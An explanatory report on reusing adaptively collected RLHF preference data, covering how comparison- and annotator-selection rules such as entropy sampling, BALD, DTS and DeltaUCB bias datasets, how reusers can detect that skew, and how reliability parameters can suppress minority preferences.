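# Reusing adaptively collected preference data: selection biases and how to handle them

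## How preference data is collected adaptively and then reused

A preference dataset records judgments about which of two AI responses is better. Developers use these datasets to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. Researchers also use preference datasets to rank models and to study what people want from AI.

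Because judgments cost money, researchers often collect them adaptively, letting an algorithm choose which responses to compare next, and sometimes whom to ask, based on earlier judgments. As a result, many of these datasets are not random samples. They suit the purpose the algorithm served, but anyone who reuses them for a different purpose is still working with comparisons chosen for the original one.

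### From a prompt to a recorded judgment

A comparison consists of one prompt, two responses and a judgment of which response is better, made by a person or model called the annotator. The preferred response need not be correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model, Flan-T5-XXL, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

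Annotators often record more than a winner. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents an NVIDIA dataset of about 40,000 comparisons. Three to five people scored each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified their score in a sentence or two. The researchers then kept the three scores that agreed most, discarded the comparison if those three were more than two points apart, and otherwise rounded their average. Scores of 2, 2, 1 and −3 would thus become 2, because the −3 is dropped before averaging.

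Preparing the data for training discards more detail. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.helpsteer3*, which formats the dataset for one training method, uses only the sign of the score, so it treats slight and strong preferences the same. A negative score makes the first response "chosen" and the second "rejected", and a positive score does the reverse.

The judgments are also noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot answers, ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They made the same choice in 68% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but it shows why statisticians treat a judgment as a draw from a probability distribution and not as a fact about the two responses.

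### From comparisons to scores

The standard way to describe that probability is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response a single score, r, and sets the chance of winning by the difference between scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

The log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1, so A wins about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives about 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%, so we can estimate the differences between scores from comparisons, but not their absolute level.

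A reward model learns such scores from comparisons. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of an existing language model with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the dataset, the training program computes the scores of the chosen and the rejected response, converts the difference into a probability that the chosen one wins, and adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 1, the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.31 and the correction to the score difference is 2.7 times as strong.

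The total loss is a sum over comparisons, so a kind of comparison that fills most of the dataset also supplies most of the loss. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) formalise this by separating the probability that people prefer one response to another from the frequency with which the dataset compares those two responses. They prove that Bradley–Terry training minimises the mismatch between predicted and actual preference probabilities, averaged over those frequencies. The choice of comparisons therefore sets the weights in that average, though this need not change the result if the scores can fit every preference.

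### One adaptive loop

Comparisons are worth choosing carefully because they are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at around $500,000. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a human judgment cost 67 cents and a GPT-4 judgment cost 6 cents. These prices are old, but the number of possible comparisons grows quickly enough to exceed most budgets. Thirty responses to one prompt make 435 pairs, and having people judge them all at 67 cents each would cost about $290.

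Many of those judgments would also provide little information. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares a pair whose outcome is nearly certain to a chess match between a world champion and a novice, which reveals almost nothing about either player's ability.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) built and released ActiveUltraFeedback, a good example of the adaptive alternative. It works through a list of prompts in batches, and each batch goes through five steps.

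1. Thirty open-weight language models each write a response to every prompt.
2. A reward model predicts a score for each response, with an uncertainty. It contains several small networks on top of a shared language model; their average is the predicted score and their spread is the uncertainty.
3. A selection rule, the algorithm that chooses the next comparison, uses those numbers to pick two of the thirty responses.
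4. An annotator judges the pair. In these experiments the annotator was a large language model, which rated each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities; the response with the higher average won.
5. The system retrains the reward model on all the judgments so far and moves to the next batch.

The last step makes the collection adaptive. Suppose responses full of bullet points lose several comparisons in the first batch. After retraining, the small networks all give such responses similarly low scores. The spread shrinks, so a rule that favors uncertain responses stops picking them. If a few of those early judgments had gone the other way, the rest of the dataset would contain different comparisons.

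Studies disagree about whether adaptive selection is worth the trouble. In ActiveUltraFeedback, language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected by Melikidze and colleagues' two new rules beat models trained on 60,000 randomly chosen ones. Three older adaptive rules did worse than random choice on the same tests. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent advantage over random choice for the rule they tried, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Their rule and the successful ones in ActiveUltraFeedback all favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. The results may differ because Oh and colleagues drew every response from the one model in training, while ActiveUltraFeedback used responses from thirty models of very uneven strength.

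According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original 2017 version of RLHF already collected preference data adaptively, by asking people about the comparisons on which a group of reward models disagreed most. Later large projects mostly did not do this, and *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) describes choosing prompts at random as the norm at that time.

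Preference data can be adaptive even when prompts are chosen at random and no one runs a selection algorithm. Lambert explains that developers want comparisons between responses from the model they are currently training, or a close relative, and that vendors deliver the judgments in weekly batches. If a team retrains its model between batches, the judgments from week one influence the model that generates the responses in week five, and so affect which comparisons the dataset contains.

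### Prompts, response pairs and annotators

Selection can enter a dataset at any of three points, and a dataset's documentation may mention only one.

Adaptive collection can select prompts, response pairs, or both. The rule in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) favours prompts unlike those already in the data, so unusual questions end up over-represented. ActiveUltraFeedback uses every prompt on its list exactly once, so a check of its topics would show nothing unusual, but it selects only one of 435 possible response pairs for each prompt. Oh and colleagues' rule first keeps the prompts on which the model's responses are most unpredictable, then selects response pairs for those prompts.

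Finally, collection can adapt by choosing which annotator to ask. People differ in expertise and attention, and experts cost more. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) designed an algorithm that decides when to ask for a judgment and whom to ask, trading reliability against cost. They note that developers usually model all their annotators as one person, even though reported disagreement in three well-known RLHF projects ranged from 23% to 37%. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the comparison and the annotator together and let reliability vary by subject, so the same person might receive questions about economics but none about jazz.

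A dataset can be uneven without being adaptive. Wang and colleagues decided in advance which kinds of prompts to include, and the finished dataset is 46% general requests, 22% code, 20% multilingual and 12% science and mathematics. These shares may not match what users ask, but no annotator's answer changed which prompts came next. One baseline in ActiveUltraFeedback is about as uneven as selection can get, because it always pairs the same small model with the same large one, but that rule is also fixed.

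A single description is enough to tell someone reusing the data how a fixed design worked. An adaptive design changes from round to round in response to the judgments collected, so reconstructing it requires a log of what the selection rule did.

The candidate pool is the set of all comparisons or annotators that the selection rule could have chosen. The selection probability, or propensity, is the chance that the rule picked a given member of the pool, as of the moment of choice. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (Roy, Ren and Yu, 2026) defines its selection rule in these terms, as a list of probabilities over all pairs of models, given the current prompt and everything observed before it.

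With three models, the pool has three pairs: A–B, A–C and B–C. In the first round, each pair might have a one-third chance of being selected for comparison. By round 200, with A and B nearly tied at the top, the selection probabilities might be 0.7 for A–B, 0.2 for A–C and 0.1 for B–C. A B–C comparison from the first round and one from round 200 look alike in the dataset, even though their selection probabilities were 0.33 and 0.1. These probabilities are separate from the chance that B beats C.

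Some rules select pairs deterministically. The method in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) draws a random batch of prompts, generates a pair of responses for each, ranks the pairs and sends the highest-ranked ones for judgment. Once the batch is fixed, those pairs have a selection probability of one and all the others have zero.

### Three reuses and their targets

Researchers most commonly reuse preference data to train another reward model. Melikidze and colleagues did this with their own data, training a new reward model separate from the one that had guided the selection. More often, researchers reuse data that another group collected. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on Skywork-Preference, which another group had assembled partly from older datasets. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses a version of the same dataset to study how reward models pick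 up superficial cues.

Preference data is also reused for benchmarking, either to rank language models by how often their responses win or to test how well a reward model predicts the judgments. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, builds its leaderboard from visitors' comparisons. Lambert points out that the same kind of interface can collect data for training or evaluation.

Other studies reuse preference data to find out which preferences people have in common. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) used GPT-4o to propose reasons behind 18,319 recorded choices. This kind of work risks what *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) calls "conflating exposure with taste", because a comparison enters the data only if someone had the chance to make it.

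Each reuse has its own target, which is the quantity the reuser wants to know, defined independently of how the data was collected. These targets can differ widely. In an invented example, one model writes long answers and another writes short ones. An adaptive rule has collected 1,000 comparisons between them, mostly on medical questions, where the outcome was harder to predict.

| Topic | Comparisons collected | Long answer wins (dataset's annotators) | Long answer wins (general public) | Share of users' prompts |
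|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 800 | 55% | 45% | 20% |
| Recipes | 200 | 90% | 80% | 80% |

In the raw data, the long answers win 620 times out of 1,000, or 62%. None of the three reuses is meant to estimate this win rate.

Someone training a reward model wants the chance that a given response wins on a given prompt, which is 55% for medical questions and 90% for recipes. The dataset can be used to estimate both to within a couple of percentage points, provided that the rule chose at random within each topic. For a benchmark, the target is how often the long-answer model would win on the prompts that users send, which is 83% because recipes make up most of the traffic. A researcher may instead want to know how often the public would prefer the long-answer model on those same prompts, which is 73%. Correcting the mix of topics raises the raw 62% to 83%, but getting from there to 73% requires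 knowing who the annotators were and how their tastes differ from everyone else's.

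## Establishing which comparisons were favoured

The topic counts made the correction possible in that example, but a released dataset may not include such counts. If its documentation states the selection rule, the rule's formula predicts which kinds of comparison are over-represented. If not, the data still contain some traces of the rule.

The rules are easiest to compare on a single prompt. Suppose four models have answered it, and the reward model guiding the selection predicts these scores:

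| Response | Predicted score | Uncertainty | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.5 to 2.9 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| D | −0.5 | 1.0 | −1.5 to 0.5 |

A and B are good, and their scores are fairly certain. C and D are probably weak, but it is unclear how weak. A selection rule has six pairs to choose from.

### Rules that follow uncertainty

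"Uncertainty sampling" can refer to quite different rules. One of them, entropy sampling, picks the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. Shen and colleagues write its score as −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first response wins. The score is highest at p = 0.5. In the example, A has a 57% chance of beating B, C has a 73% chance of beating D, and every other pair is at 90% or more, so entropy sampling picks A and B. A dataset collected this way contains too many near-ties.

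Disagreement sampling, often called BALD, uses several reward models. It scores each pair by the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If ten models all predict 50%, the score is zero because their predictions are identical. If five predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the score is 0.53 bits. Entropy sampling would rank these two pairs equally, while BALD would favour only the second.

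BALD can also skew the mix of prompts. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* tested it on a pool of about 93,000 comparisons that shared some 14,000 prompts. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, because comparisons that share a prompt tend to have similar uncertainty. The paper's modified rule, which favours unfamiliar prompts, selected batches with almost no repeated prompts until it began to run out of new ones.

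For each pair, InfoMax uses the plausible ranges to compute the first response's highest and lowest chances of winning. The highest comes from comparing the top of its range with the bottom of its rival's, and the lowest from the reverse. InfoMax then picks the pair with the biggest difference between the two. C's chance of beating D runs from 27% to 95%, a spread of 68 percentage points, while the spread for A and B is only 19 points. InfoMax therefore picks C and D, neither of which is in the pair that entropy sampling picks.

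Information-based designs take account of what the responses are like as well as how they score. A reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, called features, and its score is a weighted sum of them. Liu and colleagues give the information that one comparison provides about those weights as

p(1 − p) × (feature difference) × (feature difference)ᵀ

where ᵀ turns the column of differences into a row, so that the product is a matrix. A D-optimal design picks the batch of comparisons whose matrices add up to the largest determinant, which requires pairs that differ from each other in many features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%. The design therefore avoids foregone conclusions but will accept a fairly lopsided pair if the two responses are different enough.

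Shen and colleagues plotted the comparisons that several rules chose in a two-dimensional toy problem, with 1,000 candidate points and 200 comparisons per round. The D-optimal rule often compared many points with the same point, which the researchers call an anchoring point. Entropy sampling paired points with similar scores.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that D-optimal and similar designs account for the width of the uncertainty about a score gap but not its location. Suppose one pair's gap is between 2 and 6, and another's is between −0.5 and 0.7. The first range is wider, but it is entirely above zero, so we already know which item wins. Zhao and Jun divide the width by the size of the gap, which shifts sampling towards near-ties like the second pair. Two datasets collected with an "optimal design" can therefore differ in how close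 their comparisons are.

A rule can also favour a quality that its designers never meant to select for. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2026) selects pairs whose gradients (the changes that would raise or lower a response's score) are unlike those of pairs already chosen. Longer texts tend to have smaller gradients, so the unadjusted rule would favour short ones. To prevent this, the method rescales all gradients to the same size. Someone reusing data collected with a similar rule would want to know whether its developers did the same.

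### Rules that search for the best response

Double Thompson sampling (DTS) and MaxMinLCB are "dueling bandit" algorithms, which compare two options at a time to find the best one without showing people too many bad ones. They therefore select strong responses for comparison.

For each response, MaxMinLCB computes the worst-case chance of beating each of the others and keeps the lowest. This minimum is 48% for A (against B), 33% for B, and 2% or less for C and D. The rule picks A, which has the highest minimum, and pairs it with B, the opponent against which A's worst-case chance is lowest.

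DTS draws a random score for each response and picks the response with the highest, then redraws until a different response scores highest. The version that Melikidze and colleagues used for ActiveUltraFeedback draws each score uniformly from that response's plausible range. C and D can never score highest, because their ranges end below the start of B's. But B scores highest in only about 3% of draws, so finding a second response may take many attempts. After a set number of failures, the rule picks one at random. With a limit of ten redraws, that would happen about 70% of the time in this example, and the random pick would often be C or D. The redraw limit can therefore change which responses enter the dataset.

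The name of a selection rule does not fully specify the procedure. The survey *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) describes the original 2016 version of double Thompson sampling (DTS), which also eliminates options that are unlikely to win. *Statistical Consequences of Dueling Bandits* (Saxena, Chen and Liu, 2021) compared DTS with random choice in 5,000 simulated experiments per condition. DTS gave almost every participant a comparison that included the best option, whereas a random pair drawn from five options includes it 40% of the time. This left fewer comparisons among the other options, and random choice needed fewer participants to detect differences between options reliably.

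### Rules that seek large gaps

The simplest large-gap rule picks the pair with the largest difference in predicted scores. Melikidze and colleagues' two new rules also account for uncertainty in those scores. One of them, DeltaUCB, picks the pair with the highest best-case chance of a win. In the example, it picks A against D, where the best case is a gap of 4.7 and a 99% chance of a win.

Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws random scores as DTS does, but takes the highest-scoring response from one draw and the lowest-scoring from another. It would choose A and D about 85% of the time, A and C about 12%, and a pair containing B about 3%. DeltaUCB would choose A and D every time. Datasets from the two rules may look similar, but only DRTS gave the other pairs a nonzero probability of being chosen.

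So on the same four responses, MaxMinLCB picks A and B, InfoMax picks C and D, and DeltaUCB picks A and D.

DeltaUCB's best-case gap is the predicted gap plus a multiple of the two uncertainties. A higher multiple makes the rule favour uncertain responses more and large predicted gaps less. Melikidze and colleagues found that a multiple of 2 worked best for training a chatbot on the data and 1 for training a reward model. To reconstruct what DeltaUCB selected, we therefore need to know which multiple was used.

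There are plausible arguments both for selecting close pairs and for selecting lopsided ones. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) recommends pairs with small gaps because they produce the strongest corrections during training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a pair with no predicted gap produces a correction about ten times as strong as a pair whose winner the model already puts 3 points ahead. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) argues for clear differences in quality. It reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on pairs in which even the better response came from a weak model matched the results of a well-known recipe that used much stronger responses. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a judge is less likely to get a lopsided pair wrong. These arguments are compatible, since the first concerns how much a model learns from a correct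 label and the others concern how good the label and the contrast are. But because they favour different pairs, a reader told only that "the most informative pairs" were selected can't tell whether to expect near-ties or lopsided pairs.

One rule can do both. Oh and colleagues call their rule uncertainty-based, but it uses uncertainty only to pick prompts, and then looks for pairs with large gaps. It measures uncertainty by entropy, calculated as the average negative log-probability of whole responses. As written, this calculation doesn't adjust for length, so prompts that invite long answers will tend to rank higher. A reader who knew only the label would probably guess wrong about the pairs and might not check for the effect of length.

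### What the rules put into ActiveUltraFeedback

Melikidze and colleagues measured what each rule selected. Before simulating the selection, they generated thirty responses to each prompt and had a judge score them all. Every dataset therefore draws on the same prompts, candidates and scores, and the differences between them come from the rules and their settings.

The table gives the judge's mean scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, for the responses recorded as chosen and rejected. It includes four fixed methods for comparison. Random selection picks any two responses. The UltraFeedback method draws four at random and pairs the best with one of the others. DeltaQwen always pairs responses from the same small and large models and records the large model's response as the winner, without using a judge. MaxMin has the judge score all thirty responses and pairs the best with the worst.

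| Method | Chosen | Rejected | Gap | Source models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 4.864 | 4.683 | 0.181 | Mostly recent, large models |
| DTS | 4.855 | 4.584 | 0.271 | Mostly recent, large models |
| InfoMax | 3.666 | 3.156 | 0.510 | Tilted to small, older models |
| UltraFeedback | 4.747 | 3.810 | 0.937 | Slight tilt to better models |
| Random | 4.522 | 3.564 | 0.958 | Nearly even |
| DeltaQwen | 4.549 | 2.924 | 1.625 | Qwen 3 0.6B and 32B only |
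| DeltaUCB | 4.705 | 2.113 | 2.592 | Similar to MaxMin |
| DRTS | 4.752 | 1.968 | 2.784 | Similar to MaxMin |
| MaxMin | 4.925 | 1.605 | 3.320 | The best and worst responders |

The average gap under DRTS is about fifteen times the gap under MaxMinLCB. Random selection falls between them, so relative to random selection, DRTS skews the data towards larger gaps and MaxMinLCB towards smaller ones. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the poor training results of DTS and MaxMinLCB to their small gaps.

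InfoMax is the exception, with winners that score only slightly better than the losers under random selection. Melikidze and colleagues explain that recent, large models earned near-perfect scores so consistently that little uncertainty remained about them. The small models were erratic, sometimes good and often bad, so a rule that favours uncertain cases kept selecting them, as happened with C and D in the example. None of this is visible in the average response quality, which is 3.41 for both InfoMax and DeltaUCB across chosen and rejected responses.

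These numbers are means, so they do not show how much the gaps vary within a dataset. The scale stops at 5, which compresses the differences between excellent responses and probably makes the responses compared under DTS and MaxMinLCB look closer than people would find them. All the scores come from Qwen 3 235B, which is also one of the thirty source models. In a separate test on a public benchmark, its scores agreed with human judgments 63% of the time. The differences between the rules are much too large for this to explain them, but a gap of 0.2 in the judge's scores is not good evidence that people would find the two responses nearly equal.

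### Checking a dataset without the original code

A reuser who has only the released data can start with the **gap distribution**. They can score every response with a reward model that was not used in the collection, take the difference within each pair, and compare the histogram of these gaps with one for random pairs of responses to the same or similar prompts. A concentration near zero suggests entropy sampling or a search for the best response, while a concentration of large gaps suggests DRTS, DeltaUCB or a similar method. If each pair has only one judgment, the recorded winners can't replace these scores, because a pair shows one winner and one loser whether the better response had a 51% or a 99% chance of winning.

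The histogram can show a skew but not its cause. MaxMin, a fixed rule, produces even larger gaps than DRTS, and small gaps may only mean that every response came from one model, as in Oh and colleagues' experiments. The histogram may also look normal when the data was selected on something else, so it is worth repeating the comparison for response length and counting repeated prompts. For example, gradient-based selection like that described by Lin and colleagues could fill a dataset with short answers without making the gaps unusual.

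The scoring model's errors are harder to deal with. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* that a judge's errors can cancel out in a reference sample but stop cancelling once a rule selects the comparisons. Suppose a judge overstates the long answer's chance of winning by ten percentage points on medical questions and understates it by ten on recipes. The average error is zero in a pool split evenly between the two, but if the rule selects 80% medical questions, the judge overstates the long answer's chance by six points on average. A judge that does well on a random sample may therefore still be biased on the selected data, so human judgments on a sample of the selected pairs would be a better test.

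If the dataset records which model wrote each response, the next step is to build a **comparison graph**, with a point for each source model and a line between any two that were compared, labelled with the number of comparisons. With thirty models and random pairs, each model should appear in about 6.7% of comparisons. A dense cluster of strong models suggests DTS or MaxMinLCB, and a cluster of small, erratic models suggests InfoMax. If strong models were mostly compared with weak ones and mid-ranked models are nearly absent, a large-gap rule is more likely.

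The graph also shows where the data are sparse. Liu and colleagues note that the precision of Bradley–Terry scores depends on how well connected and balanced the graph is. If A has been compared only with B, and C only with D, no amount of data on those two pairs is enough to estimate how A compares with C.

This graph is more useful when drawn for models rather than single responses. ActiveUltraFeedback has one comparison per prompt, so a graph of its responses would be about 60,000 separate lines. But a graph of models hides which responses the rule picked within a pair of models. If DRTS picked a large model's one terrible answer, for example, the graph would show only that the large model lost. A missing line is also ambiguous, since the rule may have avoided that pair or the pool may never have contained it. D-optimal anchoring points appear only in a graph of responses, and only if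 a response could be used in several comparisons during collection.

Adaptive rules change their choices as judgments come in, so the third check is for **drift over collection time**. This involves splitting the data into blocks by date or batch number and computing the gaps, lengths, topics and model shares in each. DeltaUCB's choices, for instance, should depend more on uncertainty early on and more on predicted gaps later, as the uncertainties shrink. ActiveUltraFeedback selected 64 prompts at a time, which makes about 950 batches on its main set of prompts, so its choices could have changed considerably during collection.

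Drift has other possible causes. Lin and colleagues generate new responses from the latest model in every round, so the responses would change even if the rule chose at random. New prompts or new annotators can also cause drift. A more specific sign of adaptive selection is a model's share of comparisons rising or falling after an unusually good or bad run of results, although a team that replaces weak models by hand would produce the same pattern. The absence of drift is only weak evidence against adaptive selection, because a rule's choices may stabilise within a few batches. This check is impossible if the publisher shuffled the rows and dropped the dates.

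If the candidate pool is still available, the most informative check is to compare the dataset with it. This involves drawing one pair per prompt at random from the pairs the rule could have chosen, computing the average gap, length and model shares of the resulting dataset, and repeating the process a thousand times. If the real dataset falls far outside the simulated range on some measure, the selection favoured that quality or something associated with it. This removes the main ambiguity in the other checks, because a pool of similar responses would also produce small gaps in the simulated datasets.

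The selections have to be compared with the pool the rule could choose from in that round, though. Shen and colleagues drew 500 new prompts in each round and offered the rules a random 20,000 of the 22,500 possible pairs. Comparing a rule's selections with the whole collection of prompts would confuse what the rule rejected with what it was never offered. Even with the correct pool, the comparison covers only the qualities that someone chose to measure. It also cannot distinguish a rule that always picks the top pair from one that favours it, since each round happened only once. In the four-response example, the dataset would usually contain A and D under either DeltaUCB or DRTS, and it would not show that DRTS had a 15% chance of choosing something else.

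## Establishing whose judgments were favoured

A dataset can cover every kind of comparison evenly and still hold too many judgments from some people and too few from others. In the long-answer example, the win rate was still ten points above the public's after the mix of topics was corrected. If an algorithm chose the annotators, the direction of the skew depends on its selection criterion. Some algorithms select reliable annotators, and others select people who disagree.

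### The rationality parameter

An algorithm that looks for reliable annotators needs a way to measure reliability. The usual method adds one number per annotator to the Bradley–Terry model. If annotator j has a rationality parameter β(j), then

P(j prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(j) × (r(A) − r(B))))

The scores r are the same for all annotators. An annotator with β = 0 chooses at random, one with β = 1 follows the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, and one with a very high β almost always picks the higher-scoring response.

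Liu and colleagues show that a rationality parameter β changes the factor p(1 − p) to β²p(1 − p) in the D-optimal formula for the information from one comparison. The table gives this factor for a close pair and a lopsided one.

| Annotator's β | Close pair (gap 0.2): picks the better response | Information | Lopsided pair (gap 3): picks the better response | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 52% | 0.06 | 82% | 0.04 |
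| 1 | 55% | 0.25 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.96 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| 4 | 69% | 3.42 | over 99.9% | 0.0001 |

On the close pair, one answer from the most reliable annotator gives about as much information as 55 from the least reliable. On the lopsided pair, the most reliable annotator's answer is predictable, while a noisier annotator's occasional mistakes give some idea of how large the gap is. For any given gap, the factor is largest at the β for which the annotator picks the better response about 92% of the time. A rule that selects for information will therefore usually favour annotators with a high β, especially if it also favours near-ties.

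### Rules that look for reliable annotators

In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) simulated a restaurant recommender with 21 annotators whose reliability, β, ran evenly from 0 to 4. In each of 100 rounds, the program drew two restaurants at random and asked for a comparison from the annotator whose answer would most reduce the expected error in what it had learned. This worked better than always asking the most reliable annotator or choosing one at random. The program chose more reliable annotators early and noisier ones later, because the reliable ones quickly settled which restaurant was better and the noisier ones then showed by how much. The first and last batches of a dataset collected this way would over-represent different people.

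Freedman and colleagues tested their algorithm mainly on a system that recommends AI conferences to a student. Instead of making a recommendation, the system can use a turn to ask one of three simulated professors to compare two types of paper. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50. They ran each of 20 versions of the task 25 times, with 1,000 steps per run. The system earned more reward and learned the papers' relevance more accurately when it could choose the professor than when it got one at random.

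Freedman and colleagues point out that the middle professor can be more informative than the best one, for the same reason as in the lopsided pair above. This is unlikely with the numbers in their example, though. The relevance scores are 8, 5 and 1, so even on the widest gap the middle professor picks the better type only 52% of the time. With a thousand of that professor's answers about one pair, the estimate of its gap would have a standard error of about 6 points.

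For every combination of comparison and annotator, Liu and colleagues' algorithm multiplies β²p(1 − p) by a measure of how little information the data so far provide about the comparison's feature difference, and it picks the combination with the highest product. They simulated 20 annotators, five subjects and a budget of 1,000 judgments from 10,000 candidate comparisons. Choosing comparisons mattered more than choosing annotators: the average error in the learned reward weights was 1.25 when the algorithm chose both comparisons and annotators, 1.48 when it chose only comparisons, 2.16 when it chose only annotators and 3.30 when it chose neither. Guessing zero for every weight would have given a lower error, 1.12, so the simulation is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how accurate any of them is.

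This algorithm can give a close pair to the annotator with the highest β on that subject, so we would expect the people rated most reliable on each subject to dominate the data. Liu and colleagues also tested it on 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, with annotators sorted into 14 groups and prompts into 22 topics. They estimated a β for each group on each topic and then selected up to 5,000 comparisons. They had the trained reward models pick the best of two to four responses and averaged the human ratings of the picks. When comparisons were chosen 50 at a time, the average was 69.7 with their algorithm and 68.7 with random selection. At 100 at a time, the averages were 69.8 and 69.3. The gain is small. The paper doesn't report how many judgments came from each group, so we can't tell whether some groups lost influence.

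### Rules that look for disagreement

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, wanted minority opinions to count as much as majority ones. They tested three ways of choosing the next annotator:

- **Label minority** finds the label that is rarest so far and asks the available annotator who has used it most.
- **Semantic diversity** asks the annotator whose past items are least like the current one.
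- **Representation diversity** asks the annotator whose past items and labels are least like those of the other available annotators.

The experiments replayed existing datasets as if the labels had not yet been collected. The labels were categories such as "safe" and "unsafe", so the results may not apply exactly to comparisons. The most informative dataset was DICES, in which 172 people judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations, with about 73 judgments per conversation. The three rules used 30% to 38% fewer labels than training on the full dataset. But choosing annotators at random, one at a time, used 37% fewer, so the search for diverse opinions contributed little to the savings. The other two datasets had only three or four labels per item, so there were few annotators to choose from and the choice made little difference.

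The rules changed whose opinions the data contained. Van der Meer and colleagues checked whether the labels collected for each conversation showed about as much disagreement as the full set of labels. By the end, the levels matched on 64% of conversations with random choice, 62% with semantic diversity and 57% with label minority. They matched on only 17% with representation diversity, because the labels it collected showed too much disagreement.

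Whether that is a fault depends on how the data is reused. On DICES, the model trained with representation diversity reproduced the overall spread of opinion less well than the one trained with random choice (a divergence of 0.142 against 0.100, where lower is better), but it did better for the tenth of annotators whom each model fitted worst (0.370 against 0.453). Someone using the data selected for diversity to estimate how divided people are would overstate the division, while someone checking that a model handles unusual opinions might prefer that data to a random sample.

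### When low rationality is a different opinion

The rationality model uses the same response scores for every annotator. If an annotator often picks the lower-scoring response, the model can only account for this with a lower β for that person, whether the person is careless or has different preferences. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about which restaurants are best, and leave the problem to future work.

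Suppose 80 of 100 annotators like a formal tone and 20 like a casual one. All 100 are equally careful, and each picks the response they like better 80% of the time. Half the comparisons are between a correct and an incorrect answer, and half between a formal and a casual version of the same answer.

| Comparison | Majority (80 people) | Minority (20 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer wins | 80% | 80% |
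| Formal answer wins | 80% | 20% |

If we fit one set of scores for everyone and one β per group, with the majority's β fixed at 1, the best fit puts correct answers 1.39 above incorrect ones and formal answers 1.39 above casual ones. The minority's β is zero because they agree with those scores on 80% of the correctness pairs and 20% of the tone pairs, which averages to 50%, the same as chance.

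An information-seeking rule would multiply the value of the minority's judgments by β², which is zero here, and stop asking them. Formal answers won 68% of the tone comparisons when everyone took part, but they win 80% when only the majority does. The dataset also loses 20 good judges of correctness. Even if the minority had no opinion about tone and chose at random on those pairs, their estimated β would be about 0.5, and each of their judgments on a close pair would count for about a quarter as much as one from the majority.

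Estimating β by subject, as Liu and colleagues do, solves part of the problem. The minority would get a β of 1 on correctness and continue to receive those questions. On tone, the best estimate would be −1, but the model does not allow negative values, so the estimate would be zero and the disagreement would still look like noise.

The reliability estimate also depends on which comparisons the developers use. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving every annotator the same pair and estimating β, up to a common scale, as ln(1/P − 1), where P is the annotator's chance of picking the worse item. In the example, both groups get 1.39 on a correctness pair, but on a tone pair the majority gets 1.39 and the minority −1.39, because the majority's taste defines which item is "worse". If a project screened its annotators, anyone reusing its data should therefore find out what was in the screening test.

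In one experiment, Liu and colleagues used three language models as annotators and estimated each one's rationality (β) by comparing its choices with a reward model fitted to the dataset's existing labels. A language model with consistent but unusual preferences would have received a low value. In a separate simulation, their method remained stable when they added random errors of up to 3 to β values that ranged from 0 to 2. But those errors were unrelated to the annotators' preferences, so the test is not evidence that the method is safe when a whole group has different tastes.

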